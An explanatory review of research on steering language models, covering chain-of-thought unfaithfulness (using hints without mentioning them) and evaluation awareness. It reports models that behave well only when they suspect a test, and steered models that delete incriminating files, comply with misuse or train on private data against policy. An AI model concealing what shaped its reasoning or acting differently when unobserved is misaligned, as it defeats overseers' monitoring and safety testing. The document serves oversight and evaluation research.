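Reasoning models often use a hint without mentioning it, and steering might make them mention it. Researchers have used steering to change whether a model recognizes, or says, that it is being tested. This matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is.

### Getting a model to acknowledge a hint

In *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026) found that directions in the middle and late layers of reasoning models partly distinguish faithful traces from unfaithful ones. Steering along those directions recovered at most 46 percent of the lost monitorability, with side effects below 5 percent. Vectors built from off-policy text worked about as well as vectors built from the models' own traces.

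The 46 percent figure covers only traces that were unfaithful before steering. Traces that steering made worse are counted separately as side effects. Both numbers are necessary because almost any disturbance to the activations will make some traces start mentioning the hint and others stop.

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues therefore use the net change in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*:

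net change = (traces that start acknowledging − traces that stop) / all traces

The table shows both measures for some of their results. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of traces initially silent about the hint that started to acknowledge it.

| Model and questions | Started | Stopped | Net change | Recovery among silent traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B, GPQA, all hints | 9% | 10% | −1 point | 20% |
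| Gemma-3 12B, GPQA, professor's hint | 22% | 16% | +6 points | 49% |
| Gemma-3 12B, MMLU, professor's hint | 29% | 3% | +26 points | 76% |

In the first row, steering "recovered" a fifth of the silent traces even though acknowledgment fell slightly overall. Occhipinti and colleagues' result is much better because their side effects were small. If half of a model's traces were silent, a recovery of 46 percent would add 23 points to the acknowledgment rate, and side effects of 5 percent would subtract only a few.

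### Three models, four hints and four kinds of vector

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether this kind of steering works outside the setting where researchers build the vector. They gave Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B multiple-choice questions with a hint that always pointed to a wrong answer. The four hints were a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in a block of metadata, a way to exploit the grader, and an unethical insider tip. They used all four on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only the professor's hint on MMLU and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

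They built the vectors in four ways:

- **From the model's own traces.** Subtract the average activation in traces that ignore the hint from the average in traces that acknowledge it.
- **From templates.** Do the same with prewritten responses, which requires no generated traces or labels.
- **By optimization for one hint.** Search for the vector that makes the model most likely to write a response acknowledging that hint.
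- **By general optimization.** Search for the vector that makes the model most likely to say it will consider the hints in the problem, without naming any hint.

Steering reliably raised acknowledgment only in Gemma-3 12B. With vectors from the model's own traces, acknowledgment across the four hints rose 26 points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 7 on GPQA. On GPQA, the gain ranged from 1 point for the grader hint to 18 for the insider tip. In the two smaller models, gains for some hints roughly canceled losses for others.

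The type of vector made little difference. For Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, all four types raised acknowledgment by 24 to 28 points. A vector built for one hint or dataset also worked about as well on another as the vector built for that other hint or dataset. Across datasets, a transferred vector's effect correlated at 0.97 with that of the vector built for the test setting, but at only 0.22 with its own effect in the setting it was built for. Shared test questions inflate the first correlation, but the pattern remained when the researchers split the questions in half to correct for this.

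Nguyen and colleagues interpret this as broad generalization, but it may also be a warning sign. The optimized vectors were nearly perpendicular to the other two types in the setting where the researchers compared them. Tripling the steering strength hardly changed the effect on MMLU, which was 28, 26 and 28 points at the three strengths. If direction and strength both matter little, perhaps many other vectors would work too.

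Random vectors of equal length would test this, but the experiments didn't include any. Random changes in which traces acknowledge the hint can't alone explain the MMLU result, because nearly ten times as many traces started acknowledging it as stopped. But a disturbance that made Gemma spend longer discussing the prompt might produce the same imbalance. Alternatively, the different vectors may affect the same later computation, as Cheng and colleagues' perpendicular confidence and commitment vectors seemed to.

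The failure in the smaller models is also hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues gave every vector the same absolute length instead of scaling it to each model's activations, so steering may have been weaker relative to the activations in some models. Qwen showed a marginal gain of 4 points, and only at the highest strength. The researchers also used a probe for acknowledgment to choose the steering layer separately for each setting, so differences between datasets may partly come from the choice of layer. The probe's accuracy didn't predict how well steering worked. For Gemma-3 12B on GPQA, the hint with the most accurate probe had the smallest steering effect.

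### Disclosure or mere mention

A rise in acknowledgment doesn't necessarily mean that the model is disclosing more of what influenced it. Steering might make the model mention a hint that played no part in its answer, or might draw its attention to the hint so that it follows the hint more often. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also measured how often the model chose the hinted answer, which they call cue use, and how often it did so without acknowledging the hint:

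hidden use = traces that choose the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint / traces that choose the hinted answer

In this invented example, acknowledgment rises by 20 points in three different ways.

| Per 100 traces | Acknowledge the hint | Choose the hinted answer | Choose it silently | Hidden use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 50 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| After: real disclosure | 70 | 40 | 0 | 0% |
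| After: mere mention | 70 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| After: more use of the hint | 70 | 60 | 20 | 33% |

Hidden use isn't a sufficient measure on its own. In the last row, it falls even though the same number of traces conceal the hint, because the model follows the hint in 20 more traces and says so.

On MMLU, steering seems mostly to have made Gemma-3 12B disclose its cue use more often. Acknowledgment rose from 62 to 89 percent and hidden use fell from 31 to 5 percent, while cue use changed little, from 32 to 35 percent. The share of all traces that silently chose the hinted answer fell from about 10 to about 2 percent.

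But these figures also imply that, of the 27 extra acknowledgments per 100, roughly 11 came from traces that chose the hinted answer and 16 from traces that didn't. Some of those 16 may be honest accounts of considering the professor's opinion and rejecting it, while others may just mention it.

On GPQA with the same hint, acknowledgment rose from 55 to 62 percent, but hidden use barely changed, from 39 to 37 percent. This looks much more like the model merely mentioning the hint. Steering also lowered accuracy on MMLU by 7 points and, on average, made 2 to 3 percent more traces repetitive or incoherent.

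Choosing the hinted answer is an imperfect measure of whether a model used the hint. The model may choose that answer for unrelated reasons, or the hint may influence its reasoning without determining its choice. Nguyen and colleagues argue that models rarely choose the hinted answer for unrelated reasons, because it accounted for 76 to 87 percent of all wrong answers, compared with about a third if errors were spread evenly over three wrong options.

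Their accuracy figures without hints suggest that coincidence is more common than this implies. Gemma-3 12B got 66 percent of GPQA questions wrong with no hint. If those errors were spread evenly across the three wrong options, it would have chosen the option the hint later pointed to about 22 percent of the time. With the professor's hint it chose that option 66 percent of the time, so about a third of the apparent uses of the hint might have happened anyway. By the same calculation, about 6 of the 32 apparent uses per 100 MMLU traces might have happened anyway.

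Running each question several times with and without the hint, as Ivanova and colleagues did, would give a better estimate of the hint's influence. Keeping only the cases where the answer changed is simpler. But Meek, Sprejer and colleagues (2025), who devised the hints, point out in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* that this loses information whenever the model keeps its answer.

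A large fall in hidden use of hints may mean that traces have become more complete rather than more faithful. Zaman and Srivastava found that, in some models, more than half of the traces that failed a hint test were faithful according to other tests. The disclosure helps someone monitoring the model either way. However, the only model with a reliable effect here is an instruction-tuned chat model, so the evidence for reasoning models comes mainly from Occhipinti and colleagues.

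### Getting a model to say that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested rather than used for real work. Developers often measure it by how often the model mentions it, but this can be misleading. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned unprompted that it was being evaluated only 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. Anthropic, however, reports significantly more stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

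In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared six open-weight models' internal representations with their outputs. They built a direction from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". In every model's best layer, the direction distinguished test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7.

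A language model then scored responses to 1,000 prompts from an honesty test on a scale from 0 (no stated awareness of being tested) to 3 (strategically changing behavior because of the test). At least 93.9 percent of each model's responses scored 0. The probe's scores for the prompts correlated only weakly with the response scores (at most 0.19), and in four of the six models the correlation was no higher than for random directions.

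Steering along the same direction still changed what models wrote. Heidari and colleagues report that the average score rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points overall. In three of the four models they steered, the score rose as predicted when they pushed toward the evaluation side. The largest increase was about 0.7 points in the smaller Olmo 3 model and 0.2 in the larger one. Pushing the other way did little, because the scores were already close to zero. Some of these pushes were as large as an average activation, and the strongest made some models return empty or degenerate responses.

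These results suggest that the direction can produce statements about testing, but they don't show that it normally does. The vector comes from prompts that mention an evaluator, so adding it may have a similar effect to mentioning one in the prompt. Training seems to affect how strongly the model responds to steering. In the Olmo 3 models, the direction hardly changed after the first stage of training on example responses, but steering along it had a larger effect after each later stage.

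### A model that marks unspoken awareness

Researchers can't easily check whether steering changes a model's unspoken awareness of being tested, because they don't know when a model has recognized a test without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this by training Qwen3.5-27B to signal that recognition with a symbol. They wrote roughly 164,000 fictional documents describing a family of models that add "§" to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated, and trained Qwen on them. Further training then stopped Qwen from discussing the symbol or evaluation in its reasoning.

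They compared two ways of changing how often the symbol appeared: a sentence in the system prompt and a vector built from the original Qwen model, which almost never used the symbol. The table shows the percentage of responses with the symbol.

| Test set | Neither | Prompt: evaluation | Vector toward evaluation | Prompt: not an evaluation | Prompt: deployment | Vector toward deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
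| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 2.6 | 93.9 | 37.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| MMLU | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 90.6 |
| BBH | 63.2 | 83.3 | 62.6 | 0.9 | 61.0 | 37.9 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 0.9 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that prompts steer better than vectors. This is clearly true for increasing the symbol's use and for eliminating it on exam-like questions. But the vector reduced the symbol's use more than the "deployment" prompt did on all 14 test sets in their comparison. The "evaluation" and "not an evaluation" prompts also have an advantage because they directly state whether the condition in the fictional documents applies.

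The vector that steered best was a poor probe, with a median AUROC of 0.485 for predicting the symbol across four test sets, at the position where probes generally worked best. The best of the ten probes reached only 0.661, so none detected unspoken awareness reliably.

This model may not represent the kind of awareness that matters most for safety. Its symbol appeared mainly on questions that look like exams. On HarmBench, 14 percent of the original model's traces included a suspicion that someone was testing its intentions, but only 5 percent of the trained model's responses contained the symbol.

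### Suppressing awareness and watching what the model does

Developers have also used steering to check whether a model would behave worse if it didn't recognize that it was being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes steering at every token against each of 14 vectors that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were features from sparse autoencoders, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between the activations for pairs of prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one a real scenario.

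The main test used 100 honeypot prompts, scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave when no one seems to be watching. In one, a company's assistant could delete incriminating files while logging was off. The table includes two other tests.

| Test | Stated awareness without steering | Misaligned actions without steering | Highest rate with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypot prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
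| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

All 14 vectors reduced stated awareness on the honeypot prompts, but most raised the rate of misaligned actions only to between 1 and 5 percent or not at all. As a control, Anthropic steered along ten random features of the same length as the chosen ones. These reduced awareness less and produced no misaligned actions in roughly 1,000 runs, so neither chance nor general disturbance is likely to explain a rate of 8 or 9 in 100.

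The control is incomplete, though, because the four vectors from prompt pairs kept different lengths, which the random features didn't match. Anthropic also tuned the steering strength to produce the largest visible effects without degrading the output. The 8 to 9 percent is therefore closer to a maximum under this method than an estimate of how Sonnet 4.5 would behave in real use. It was still below the roughly 11 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 without steering.

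An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive, and suppressing some vectors raised its misconduct above Sonnet 4's rate. In longer, simulated conversations with the final model, suppressing several vectors also increased concerning behavior, and the strongest effects were much larger than those of random features. The model mostly complied with harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful aims of its own. In one case, it trained a system on private user data after acknowledging that this violated the stated policy.

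Anthropic (2026) ran similar tests on Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the results in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), reports modest increases in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and limited effects otherwise. He writes that steering reduced spoken awareness but seemed to affect unspoken awareness much less.

The web page *Evaluation Awareness*, which summarizes Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a similar pattern in which cooperation with misuse increased but deception and power-seeking changed little. It also describes a positive correlation between awareness and misconduct across six steering conditions. If correct, this reverses the trend in Sonnet 4.5 and doesn't fit a simple account in which less awareness means worse behavior. Anthropic still used white-box analyses to check its alignment assessment in the *System Card*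 (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September.

### Separating awareness from refusal

Suppressing awareness may also suppress something else that affects behavior. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, tested this by changing individual neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activity, to the residual stream. They selected the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mention being tested and other sentences in the same traces, then held those neurons at their average activity for the other sentences.

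Without this intervention, between 12.6 and 51.8 percent of traces mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. Holding 5,000 neurons this way cut the share to at most 1.4 percent. Holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers had little effect. Suppressing more of the selected neurons also made the reasoning model QwQ-32B refuse fewer harmful requests.

The missing statements about testing explain little of the drop in refusal. Feng and colleagues looked at questions on which QwQ never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. Holding 30,000 of the selected neurons still lowered refusal on these questions from 56.5 to 46.4 percent, while holding random neurons lowered it only to 54.5 percent. Holding only 1,000 of the selected neurons greatly reduced statements about testing but left refusal almost unchanged. Either effect can therefore occur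 largely without the other.

They then repeated the intervention but removed its effect along a refusal direction, which they had built by comparing refused and answered requests. If Δ is the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output and r is the refusal direction with length 1, they kept only:

Δ − (r · Δ) r

For example, if r is (1, 0) and Δ is (−3, 2), removing the component of Δ along r leaves (0, 2), so the change no longer pushes the model away from refusing. If plain suppression lowers refusal from 60 to 50 percent and suppression without that component lowers it only to 55 percent, half of the decline came through the refusal direction. Feng and colleagues used this comparison to divide the actual decline into three parts.

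| Source of the decline in refusal | Share |
|---|---|
| Missing statements about being tested | 4–10% |
| Change along the refusal direction | 48–57% |
| Unspoken awareness and other internal changes | 39–47% |

The first share is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The third is an upper limit for unspoken awareness, because it includes every other internal change. Holding the selected neurons lowered the reading of a probe for unspoken awareness, even before the model had started to reason. But the reading fell by 1.07 with random neurons and 1.98 with the selected ones, so about half of the decline may be general disturbance.

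The middle share, which is half of the effect, may still involve awareness. If a neuron becomes active when the model recognizes a test and then pushes the model toward refusing, it is part of how awareness changes behavior, yet this method would count its effect under the refusal direction. The experiment shows that the same neurons are involved in both awareness and refusal, but not whether one causes the other.

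### Did the model act on a belief about being tested?

A model that behaves worse when steered away from evaluation awareness may have behaved well before partly because it recognized the test. In that case, the original test overstated how safely the model would act in real use. But the steering vector may instead have changed the model's behavior directly, for example by making it less cautious. If so, the worse behavior is weak evidence of how safely the unsteered model would act in real use.

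Anthropic favors the first explanation for part of the effect on Sonnet 4.5. The prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct, and random features produced no misconduct. In unsteered runs of the earlier version, four of the features also predicted misaligned behavior slightly better than chance, even when the model hadn't mentioned a test. The financial crimes result is also consistent with this explanation, since Sonnet 4.5 rarely suspected a test there and suppressing awareness changed nothing, though those scenarios may have been less tempting.

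Better evidence that these vectors can act through awareness comes from models trained to show it in an arbitrary way. One such model used the symbol "§", which has no natural connection to caution or ethics. Donnelly and colleagues built their vector without using the symbol, yet the vector raised the symbol's rate on HarmBench from 5.0 to 40.8 percent, presumably because it affected something that the model had learned to treat as a sign of evaluation. Donnelly and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to add type hints to its code only during evaluations. Steering toward deployment reduced this behavior. But in both cases, training had deliberately linked the behavior to evaluation, so we can't infer from these results how much of an ordinary model's good conduct depends on the same link.

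The second explanation is also plausible for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic acknowledges that its vectors may combine awareness with alignment, although it considers this unlikely. If one entry of an activation represents awareness and another represents caution, subtracting (1, 1) lowers both, and we can't tell from the model's behavior which change affected it. In the scenario with the incriminating files, the steered model deleted them without any reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic suggests that steering may have impaired the model's reasoning or made it take the available actions without considering the ethics.

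A model may use features such as "Fake or suspicious content" to recognize both staged tests and real fraud. Anthropic similarly suggests that Opus 4.6 may recognize misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. If so, suppressing that suspicion would also make the model more cooperative with real criminals, and the test without suppression might have predicted its normal behavior quite well.

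Mowshowitz thinks this shouldn't be hard to test. One approach would be to apply the same vector to realistic harmful requests that the model doesn't suspect are tests. If cooperation rises just as much there, the vector is probably weakening caution or the ability to recognize misuse. If it rises only where the model suspects a test, the first explanation becomes much more likely. The controls should include vectors that reduce general suspicion without referring to tests, because random features are unlikely to do that. Comparing the vector with a prompt that says the situation is real would also help, although the prompt could itself make the model suspicious.
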